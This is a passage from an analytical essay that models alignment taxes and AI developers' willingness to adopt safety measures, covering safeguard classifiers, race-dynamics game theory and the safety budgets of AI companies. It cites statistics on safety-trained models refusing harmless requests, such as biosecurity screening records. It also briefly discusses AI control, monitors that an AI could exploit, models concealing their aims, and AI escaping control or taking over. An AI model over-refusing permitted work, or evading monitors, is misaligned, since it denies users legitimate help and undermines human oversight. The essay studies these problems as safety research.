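Setting ΔC to zero gives the safety available without any change in capability, which is B sin α. This equals B when the two directions are at right angles and half of B when the angle between them is 30°. Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, which is 0 at right angles and 0.75 at 30°.

Young interprets a rate of 1 to mean that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Under the equation, this is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, safety and capability rise together. Squaring the cosine removes this distinction, so the rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and a high rate could accompany either a positive or a negative tax.

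The theory divides the rate into two parts. One is irreducible and comes from a real connection between safety and a capability. The other exists only because the model has too few dimensions to keep safety separate from unrelated capabilities. This second part is roughly m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions, so it shrinks as d grows unless m grows as fast. As an illustration, with 400 unrelated capabilities, it would fall from 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions to 0.025 in one with 16,000.

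A developer could test this by measuring the loss on each task across models of different sizes. Under the theory, the tax is an engineering problem if the loss shrinks with size, but if the loss levels off, safety and the task conflict, and someone has to change the objective or accept the loss. A funder of work to reduce the tax would want to know which case applies. The theory depends on the assumption that safety and capability are linear directions in the model, and Young doesn't count earlier findings as evidence for it, since other theories would fit them too.

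### The running cost of safeguards

Companies can also add safeguards around a model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

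The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published the following year, had a much lower alignment tax. It adds about 1% to compute, by an estimate based on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the compute reduction came from checking conversations in two stages. A probe that needs very little compute, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, checks every conversation, and only those it flags go to a more compute-intensive classifier. The peer-reviewed paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with running the more intensive classifier on every conversation.

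These are the company's own figures, but they come from production traffic, so they are more informative about a commercial developer's costs than most academic benchmarks. They don't include the development tax. Anthropic mentions more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system, about a working year for one person, and the research behind it must have taken far longer. A developer that copied the published design would avoid some of that work.

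Keeping a model's reasoning readable is a different kind of protection. It lets a second model check the chain of thought for signs of deception or cheating, provided the chain of thought reveals enough. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and measured how well a monitor could detect particular behaviours. The score multiplies the share of relevant cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so random guessing scores 0.25.

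OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could often run a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. The paper calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the small loss of capability that occurs when the developer could have spent the extra computing power on letting the large model reason for longer. Both amounts describe the same trade-off in different units, so a model of research value should include only one of them.

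The comparison is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability only on mathematics, science and coding, and didn't consider how long users wait. A smaller model that generates more reasoning before answering may be slower, and for some products that will matter more than the cost of computing.

### What benchmark losses leave out

A model can keep its full score on a mathematics test and still refuse a nurse's question about a fatal dose. In SAVeR², safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 4.7% to 47.7% across three test sets. Sun and colleagues then added training on harmless prompts, which lowered the rate to 22.3%. The reasoning average of 64.8 seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. A reader who saw only the reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that this version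 had almost no alignment tax.

The test prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But some users work with such material all day. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign records and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biosecurity company would find Sonnet 5 hard to use for this job. Anthropic's figure of one harmless query in 2,000 comes from a different model and safeguard, so it isn't directly comparable. Still, the average refusal rate across all traffic can be tiny even when a few professions get most of the refusals.

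Benchmarks can also overstate what a technique costs a company, because they leave out the lawsuits, scandals and lost contracts the company avoids when its model refuses to help with a poisoning. The net cost to the company is what matters for adoption. None of the experiments above measures it, and converting benchmark points into computing power, as Leike proposed, captures only part of it.

### Negative taxes

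Some safety techniques may earn companies more than they cost. An alignment windfall is usually defined as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI and also to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is one proposed example. Its product splits research questions into steps that users can check, and its customers pay for accuracy.

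Training on human feedback is the main example. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far better aligned than it was before this training, and that competition has pushed the leading laboratories to use it. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that the training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. That would fit Young's idea that part of the tax shrinks as models grow.

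This is compatible with the losses that Ouyang and Lin measured. A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use as an assistant, so feedback training can make it a much better product while slightly lowering its translation score.

One commenter on the essay objected to the baseline, arguing that the fair comparison is with a model trained only on feedback about helpfulness. Such a model would probably be at least as capable and wouldn't annoy users by refusing requests, so harmlessness training still imposes an ongoing tax. The objection has some merit, but a company might not be able to sell the purely helpful model. Nathan Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 trained that way and found that it proposed targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. The tax on harmlessness is probably negative until the model stops embarrassing its developer, and positive after that.

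Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average without making a safe transformative system any easier to build than a dangerous one. The essay's writers agreed that the first doesn't imply the second, and said they were interested in techniques that do both.

The most important objection for research value is that companies that adopt techniques to improve their products will favour whatever customers notice, such as politeness and reliability in ordinary use. A model that conceals its aims could do well on both. As an illustration, two techniques could have the same R and s but differ in the other factors. A windfall that almost everyone adopts might have a = 0.9 but remove only 5% of the catastrophic risk (e = 0.05), and companies would have developed most of it anyway, so c = 0.1. A costly technique might have a = 0.2, e = 0.5 and c = 0.5. The product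 of the three factors is 0.0045 for the windfall and 0.05 for the costly technique, which makes the costly technique worth eleven times as much. A windfall with a higher e could easily be worth more. A negative tax is evidence only about adoption, so a funder still has to estimate how much the technique reduces the risk.

### Paying the tax only where the risk is

According to a 2026 proposal, if less than 1% of tasks carry most of the catastrophic risk, a developer could reserve slow, costly and heavily vetted AI agents for those tasks and use ordinary agents for the rest. This challenges the usual argument that a rival will undercut any company that pays for expensive safety measures, which assumes the company has to pay for them on every task.

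If all tasks normally cost the same and a share f of them instead costs m times as much, the total cost rises by a fraction f × (m − 1). Multiplying the cost of 1% of tasks by ten adds 0.01 × 9, or 9%, to the total. Multiplying the cost of 0.1% of tasks by a hundred adds 9.9%. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety technique makes a task ten times as expensive and that the riskiest 1% of tasks carry 80% of a developer's risk. Using the technique only on those tasks would cover 80% of the risk for a 9% tax, whereas using it on every task would multiply the total cost by ten.

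The proposal is to start with tasks that are plainly critical, such as developing and deploying frontier models. Companies can also arrange their work so that few tasks are critical, just as they give a few employees access to the bank account and require everyone else to submit requests. Anthropic already applies this principle to conversations with two-stage classifiers, which run a check that uses little compute on every conversation and one that uses more on a few.

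Mistakes in choosing the tasks can use up the saving. If screening adds 1% to costs and flags 5% of tasks instead of 1%, a tenfold cost on the flagged tasks brings the total tax to 46%. Missed tasks add no cost, but they leave risk uncovered. If a screen finds tasks carrying only half of a developer's risk, that developer contributes at most half of its share to *a*, however good the expensive agents are (again, illustrative numbers). Screening will be least reliable when a harmful project consists of many steps that each look routine, or when the AI system is trying to make a dangerous action look ordinary.

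The cost also falls unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A developer with a broad range of customers can spread a 9% cost over all of them, while a company that works only on critical tasks faces the full tenfold cost and so has the strongest reason to look for a supplier that doesn't charge it.

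## From cost to adoption: what developers are willing to pay

A 9% alignment tax might be trivial for one company and out of the question for another. To turn a tax into a chance of adoption, a modeller can compare it with the developer's willingness to pay, W, the largest alignment tax the developer will accept. The developer adopts the technique if W is at least as large as the tax, τ, so for a single developer that uses the technique on everything or nothing,

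a = P(W ≥ τ)

The formula uses a probability because outsiders can't observe W, and managers may not know it themselves until someone asks them to delay a release.

### The threshold in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that W and τ are both slowdowns in a developer's progress. The median W is 5%, and the logarithm of W follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This is a lognormal distribution, which suits a quantity that can't fall below zero but could easily be several times larger than expected. It gives about a two-thirds chance that W lies between 1.8% and 13.6%. Adoption is then

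a = Φ(ln(m/τ) / σ)

where m is the median W, σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table applies the result to the illustrative research programme from the start, with R = 10%, s = 0.3, e = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Alignment tax | Adoption | Value in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 620 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 1,830 |
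| 5% | 0.50 | 3,750 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 6,150 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 7,100 |

Cutting the tax fourfold, from 20% to 5%, raises adoption from 0.08 to 0.50. Raising the median W fourfold, from 5% to 20%, while the tax stays at 20% has the same effect, because adoption depends on m and τ only through their ratio, m/τ. A funder can therefore compare engineers who make a monitor cheaper with campaigners who persuade companies to accept a higher tax, by asking how much each multiplies that ratio per dollar. The formula leaves out one advantage of campaigning, which is that a higher W helps every safety technique rather than just the monitor.

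Lowering a tax is most valuable when the tax is close to what developers will accept. Halving it from 10% to 5% adds 0.26 to adoption, while halving it from 80% to 40% adds less than 0.02. Adoption also depends on the spread of W. If σ were 2 instead of 1, adoption would rise to 0.24 at a 20% tax and fall to 0.68 at a 2% tax. Someone who knows little about what developers will accept should therefore give a high-tax technique better odds of adoption, and a low-tax technique worse odds, than someone who is confident about the median.

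With several developers, the formula becomes a = Σ wᵢ P(Wᵢ ≥ τ), where wᵢ is again each developer's share of the risk. Take the earlier example of four careful developers with 5% of the risk each and a reckless one with 80%. Let the median W be 10% for each careful developer and 1% for the reckless one, with σ = 1 for all five. Adoption is 0.05 at a 20% tax and 0.38 at a 2% tax, where each careful developer already has a 95% chance of adopting. Cutting the tax further to 0.5% hardly affects the careful developers but raises overall adoption to 0.80, because the reckless developer probably adopts too. A researcher who asks only the careful developers whether the tax is low enough will stop reducing it too early.

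### Safety against usefulness

The safety-usefulness tradeoff model (2026) by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes where W comes from and how a developer uses it. In the model, a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness picks the safety measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice reduces risk more, or try to get the developer to give up more. The sacrifice can range from accepting a few safety measures to not training or deploying a model whose risks the developer can't control.

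W has to cover all of these measures together, which the threshold formula ignores. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer will accept a total slowdown of 5%. A monitor would remove 30% of its risk for a 2% tax, extra testing 20% for another 2%, and a safer training method 25% for 4%. The developer adopts the monitor and the testing. It then has 1% left and rejects the training method, even though a 4% tax alone would have been within its limit. A new technique's tax should therefore be compared with what remains of W after the developer has adopted the measures that remove more risk per point of tax.

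In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris described 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that would probably remove most of the misalignment risk from AI systems able to replace AI researchers. But he had "updated drastically downward" on how many of them companies have the time or appetite to do. If each measure carried an illustrative tax of 0.5%, the taxes would total 20%, and a developer with W = 5% would adopt ten of the 40.

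In one version of his model, the developer is rushed but reasonable. Its leaders share their adviser's values and beliefs but can't go as slowly as they would like, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and they think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. The developer weighs action risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that somebody else causes one while it holds back.

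Suppose a technique lowers such a developer's action risk from 10% to 5%, and every 1% of slowdown adds 0.15 percentage points of inaction risk. The developer would accept a slowdown of up to W = 5 / 0.15, or about 33%, so it adopts the technique if the slowdown is 20%. If new evidence convinces its leaders that their AI is only half as dangerous as they thought, the technique removes only 2.5 points of risk by their estimate, W drops to about 17%, and they reject it.

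A reasonable developer's W grows with the technique's effectiveness, *e*, and with the danger the developer perceives, so doubling *e* helps adoption as much as halving the tax. An estimate that gives every technique the same W will underestimate adoption of strong techniques and overestimate adoption of weak ones. This also weakens the earlier concern that the tax on strong protection will be too high for developers to adopt it, since a reasonable developer will accept a higher tax for stronger protection.

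Capability research can also increase a developer's safety budget, which is a less welcome implication. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, a developer that progresses faster can give up more of it for safety. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice than it first appears, because advances spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

In the other version, limited political will, the developer cares much less about the risk than the people trying to influence it, but those people have some leverage. The simplest case is a negotiation with employees who can threaten to quit. The company agrees to make changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose the ones they think would add the most safety within that limit. The threshold formula therefore still works, and the employees' bargaining power sets W. If a company shares their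 values and only doubts the danger, evidence of the danger can also raise W. Shlegeris expects that evidence to be confusing enough for AI companies to discredit some of it.

The model fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy people with different beliefs, such as poorly informed staff, outside assessors who need arguments that their audience will accept, or regulators with other priorities. The company then looks for the lowest-tax measure that will satisfy them. It may prefer a weak measure that outsiders can check to a stronger one with the same tax. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain. For them he would estimate political feasibility, which also depends on how easy the request is to understand, who happens to like it and whether anyone can verify compliance. The tax is an important predictor of feasibility but might account for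 less than half of it.

A modeller can add this to the threshold as a separate condition. If a 2% tax gives adoption of 0.82, but a measure of this type has only a 30% chance of appealing to the audience the company wants to satisfy, adoption falls to about 0.25 (again illustrative, and assuming the two conditions are independent). Lowering the tax further could then add at most 0.05. Shlegeris is enthusiastic about AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are working against their developer, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than they can evaluate alignment. He expects that to help when a company isn't sincerely trying to make a technique work.

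### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company with almost no safety budget, where ten employees are really concerned about catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company as a whole pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take this danger very seriously. He contrasts it with a developer that wants a safety case, an argument that its system is acceptably safe. Such a developer might insist on less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to get around the safety measures. Shlegeris thinks developers under competitive pressure probably won't hold themselves to that standard.

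The ten employees have a fair amount of freedom, as long as the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. Their measures have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to be very easy for everyone else to follow, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. The team can run something as complicated as it likes if nobody outside it has to deal with the complexity.

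In effect, the company has one W for computing power and another, close to zero, for its other employees' time. It might keep a monitor that uses 2% of computing power and runs in the background. It probably wouldn't keep an approval step that takes each engineer five minutes a day, even though that is only 1% of an eight-hour day. Researchers who report a technique's tax as a single percentage hide this difference.

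Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought both assumptions were too generous. The argument in the comments about computing power began with headcount: if the company has about 1,000 researchers, a team of ten might expect 1% of the computing power. A commenter who had argued for 3% thought the team could get more than its share by proposing things that other people in the company also had reason to want, such as monitoring how employees use AI internally. Shah also started from 1% but thought the team would usually get less. He argued that safety staff don't do the kind of work that needs the most computing power, and that their work must be less useful to the company than what its other researchers do, or those researchers would already be doing it. He estimated the team's share at about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually well-chosen group.

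Anthropic's classifiers illustrate what this tenfold disagreement means. If running models takes half of a company's computing power (a hypothetical share), the newest version, with its overhead of about 1%, would use about 0.5% of the total. That fits within a budget of 1% or 3%, but not 0.3%. The previous version, with an overhead of 23.7%, would use almost 12%, more than any of these budgets. Shah didn't think the number was crucial, because he believed 0.3% was enough for useful safety work.

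His bigger objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work undisturbed, since even asking a colleague for information disturbs it. He thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complex production systems are and how constrained the companies building them are. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers get a system barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

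The reply was that Shah was relying too much on Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten employees would mostly work on AI systems used inside the company. Shah had already made an exception for one such measure, saying he could imagine the team monitoring internal AI systems asynchronously, which means checking a system's actions afterwards instead of holding up its work. That would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the team could combine it with analyses the company wanted. On Google, he said he would bet that more employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree with him about how badly information flows in large, fast-moving organisations.

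Both sides therefore accept background monitoring but disagree about how much more is possible. For a company like this, an estimate of *a* could reasonably be well above zero for a monitor that reads logs, but should be close to zero for a training method that every team has to build into its work. Whether the technique needs other people's cooperation matters more than the size of the computing budget.

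Other commenters raised obstacles that even a free technique would face. A company might stop teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. It might also use AI to do so much of its research that a small, trusted group could develop the most dangerous system in secret. The ten employees would then be monitoring everything except that system, and the company would contribute very little to *a*.

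In the Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris explains that he has since become less keen on relying on a few insiders and relatively keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He still thinks it reasonably likely that small numbers of people using techniques that require little sacrifice from companies will be an important source of risk reduction. A commenter on the essay questioned whether these techniques would keep working, because many monitors have weaknesses that an AI system could exploit and AI systems are getting better at hacking. If the techniques do stop working, one could pass the threshold easily and lose most of its effectiveness a year later.

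### OpenAI's 20%

One commenter on the ten-employee scenario thought 3% of a company's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This fixed the amount while the company was growing quickly, so the pledge could become a much smaller share of its total computing power.

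Suppose OpenAI had by then secured 100 units of computing power a year, and that it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. Over four years it would use 1,500 units. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the total would be 80 units, or 5.3% of the company's total use. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the share would be 1.3%. The commenter's claim is true only on the second reading.

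The team apparently never found out which reading was right. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reports that nobody gave it a clear way to calculate the figure. One source said the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely rejected this team's requests. According to one source, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

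The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the main claim, though not any particular figure.

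A figure came later. Tech Brew relays a report in the *New Yorker* that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is between a tenth and a twentieth of the headline promise, if both percentages refer to the same total. A modeller who had taken the pledge at face value and set the median W at 20% would have given a technique with a 5% tax a 0.92 chance of adoption. With a median of 1.5%, the chance is 0.11. (Both keep the illustrative σ of 1.)

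This calculation needs caution because the pledge was for research, while W is what a developer will give up to use a technique. A company might spend little on a long-term research team and still pay for a safeguard on a product that could soon embarrass it. It might also pay far more after a frightening accident than before. Still, the episode shows that even a public promise with a number attached is weak evidence of how much a company will spend. A funder relying on a company's promise can better judge how much to discount it from the budgets that company has delivered than from the promise's wording.

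The episode also bears on Shlegeris's idea that W depends on the bargaining power of employees. Kahn's sources said that once Sutskever was gone, the Superalignment team had nobody influential enough to secure its computing power. He had voted to remove Altman and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. OpenAI's employees as a whole had a great deal of power that November, when they rebelled against the board and Altman got his job back. Employees can push a company toward safety or away from it, so a modeller needs to know what the most valuable ones want before counting their leverage as part of the safety budget.

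OpenAI has also paid for safety research elsewhere, including through a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. Grants like this can make technical success more likely, but they are weak evidence about W, because a developer can make them without slowing down any of its models and can ignore whatever the researchers find.

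### Takeover risk and political will

The risk figures that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives for different levels of political will come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes five situations, from the most will to the least:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive investment in safety while AI capabilities advance slowly.
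- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power, much like the ten employees.
- Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the priority is to create some political will.

He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In August 2026 he put the overall risk of some form of takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). The definitions may differ, but an overall estimate between the two figures is about what one would expect if he considers neither Plan A nor Plan E certain.

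A developer's lead gives a rough estimate of how much slowdown it would accept for safety. If a developer needs T months of full-speed work to reach some level of capability and is L months ahead, it can cut its speed by a fraction L / (T + L) and still get there no later than its nearest rival. With an illustrative T of 24 months, the leads in Plan C would allow a slowdown of 8–27%, and the time in Plan B would allow 33–60%. These are upper limits, since a company that uses its whole lead for safety has no time left to recover from mistakes. A company might also prefer to work at full speed and then pause, which uses the same amount of time.

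The 68-point gap between Plans A and E reflects differences in lead time as well as in willingness to use safety techniques, so it doesn't measure the value of adoption alone. Ten years of research would produce better techniques than a few months would, which means that the formula's terms for technical success and effectiveness rise along with adoption.

The gap between them can be divided between adoption and extra research in more than one way. Suppose that universal use of the techniques available without any extra time would cut the risk from 75% to 45% (the 45% is illustrative). If adoption is added first and time second, adoption gets credit for 30 points and the extra research for 38. If the research comes first, it achieves nothing until someone uses it, so adoption gets credit for all 68. Both calculations are correct, because the factors multiply. To isolate the effect of adoption,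 Greenblatt would have to give the risk for two situations with the same lead time but different use of safety techniques.

The two worlds may also differ in other ways. Governments that cooperate on the scale of Plan A have probably seen evidence that frightened them, which could mean the underlying problem is harder in their world. They may also be better at handling other dangers. A campaign that moved the world from one plan to another might therefore change the risk by more or less than the difference between Greenblatt's figures.

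The spread is more useful as a reason not to multiply average risk by average adoption, since developers are likely to adopt the most where the least risk remains. Suppose Plan A and Plan E are equally likely, and an expensive new technique would remove half of the remaining risk, but developers would use it only under Plan A. Ignoring technical success and the counterfactual share, the expected fall in risk is 0.5 (the chance of Plan A) × 7% (the risk remaining under it) × 0.5 (the share removed), or 1.75 percentage points. Average risk is 41% and average adoption is 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give about 10 points, almost six times the correct figure.

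A technique that removed only a tenth of the risk, but cost so little that even careless companies used it, would lower the expected risk by 4.1 points in the same example. This is a favourable case, because under Plan E even a very cheap technique might go unused. Still, the result fits Greenblatt's conclusion that people should concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, where some developers will make an effort but can't make a large one.

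## Competitive pressure between developers

A company that spends a month on safety loses a month's income, and if a rival is close behind, it may also lose its lead. The alignment tax is the same with or without a rival, but the company's willingness to pay it, W, is probably much smaller when a rival is close. Game theorists have modelled this pressure for more than a decade, and in 2026 the companies' conduct gave some evidence of how strong it is.

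### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

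µ determines how much capability matters. If µ is large, differences in capability between teams usually exceed anything a team could gain by cutting precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. A team with E = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with E = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

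Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and E = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. By symmetry they choose the same safety level q, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which here is ε. Replacing the rival's win with its own is worth q × E, which here is q, so the team gains qε. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now ε more likely to fail, which is an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance at q = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams, the same reasoning gives q = µ/(En), up to a maximum of 1.

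Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. Putting illustrative numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, E = 1, µ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 teams, E = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
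| 5 teams, E = 1, µ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 teams, E = 1, µ = 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Lower enmity between teams and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

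The surprising result is that development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor how close their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind also cuts them.

The last column is the most useful for estimating W, because there the leader's safety depends only on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, E is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can win only by dropping its own safety below 0.2, which would give it an AI with at most a 20% chance of working. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a success it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. It would have a reason if the leader chose a higher safety level. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason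 to undercut it is its lead divided by E.

In this model W is therefore the lead divided by the enmity. Only the winner's precautions count, so *a* is the chance that the leader can afford the technique. With everyone's capabilities known, that chance is

a = (1 − Eτ/µ)ⁿ

where τ is the tax, measured as a loss of score, and Eτ is no more than µ. With τ = 0.2, µ = 1 and E = 1, adoption is 0.64 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams raises it to 0.81. (These are illustrative values again.)

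The model is more reliable about the direction of effects than about their size. An enmity of 1 is extreme for two companies, though perhaps not for two governments. Teams in the model choose their safety level once and never see how the others respond. The model also assumes that losers can't cause a disaster, which is hard to accept for AI companies a few months apart, since a company in second place can still build a system that escapes its control.

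### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, while 5% goes to safety and the rest serves customers. Each adds to a shared risk, because a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and earlier arrival improves its odds.

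Gan's numbers are illustrative. He takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. He then sets the importance of arriving early at the value that would make racing companies choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. At that value, a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

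| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues on a large scale even at a share of 0.06%, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the companies have about 2,900 times as much as they started with.

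Gan's equations also give a value for W in months. A month's delay lowers a racing company's expected value by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Total hazard in the scenario is about 1.39, and each company contributes a third of it. If a technique removes 2% of the hazard from the company's own systems, an illustrative figure, total hazard falls by 0.0092. Dividing this by the combined monthly loss of 0.0275 gives W = 0.34 months, or about ten days.

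If speed had no effect on the prize, a month's delay would reduce its expected value by only the 0.25%, and W would be 3.7 months. If a rule made all three companies use the technique, total hazard would fall by three times as much and no company would lose ground to a rival. Each company would then accept a delay of 11 months for the technique, compared with ten days if it were acting alone. An estimate of adoption that treats W as a fixed trait of a company leaves out this 33-fold difference.

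Gan separates two reasons why companies create more risk when racing than under the common rule. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only its own third of the damage from a catastrophe it makes more likely. Removing the competition closes 91% of the gap in risk if it is removed first and 39% if the other cause is removed first, for an average of 65%. If full speed carried a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average would fall to 44%.

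Gan fits the contest to an assumed speed of racing, so the model isn't independent evidence that real companies care this much about being first. The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or its risk is below about 12%. The companies' decisions in the model don't account for income from customers along the way, which might lead a real company to slow down less or more.

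### Whether rivals respond to restraint

If only one of Gan's three companies adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that having more companies shifts resources towards speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, their model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its rivals should slow down too.

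In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one company slows down slightly depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins. When N companies are nearly level, rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, the prize is always large enough. With three, it must be more than three times what each company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. A funder who expects one careful company to set an example should therefore be less confident when there are many frontier developers.

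Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of companies above which all of them keep racing, even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the UChicago News article that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This limits the effect of evidence of danger. More danger means a higher W for the rushed but reasonable developer in Redwood Research's model, but above the critical number, a company could accept every warning about the risk and still race.

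### Observation and secrecy

The models above leave out that companies can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and the institutions around it, rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

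A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. They then compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to advance together along the threshold.
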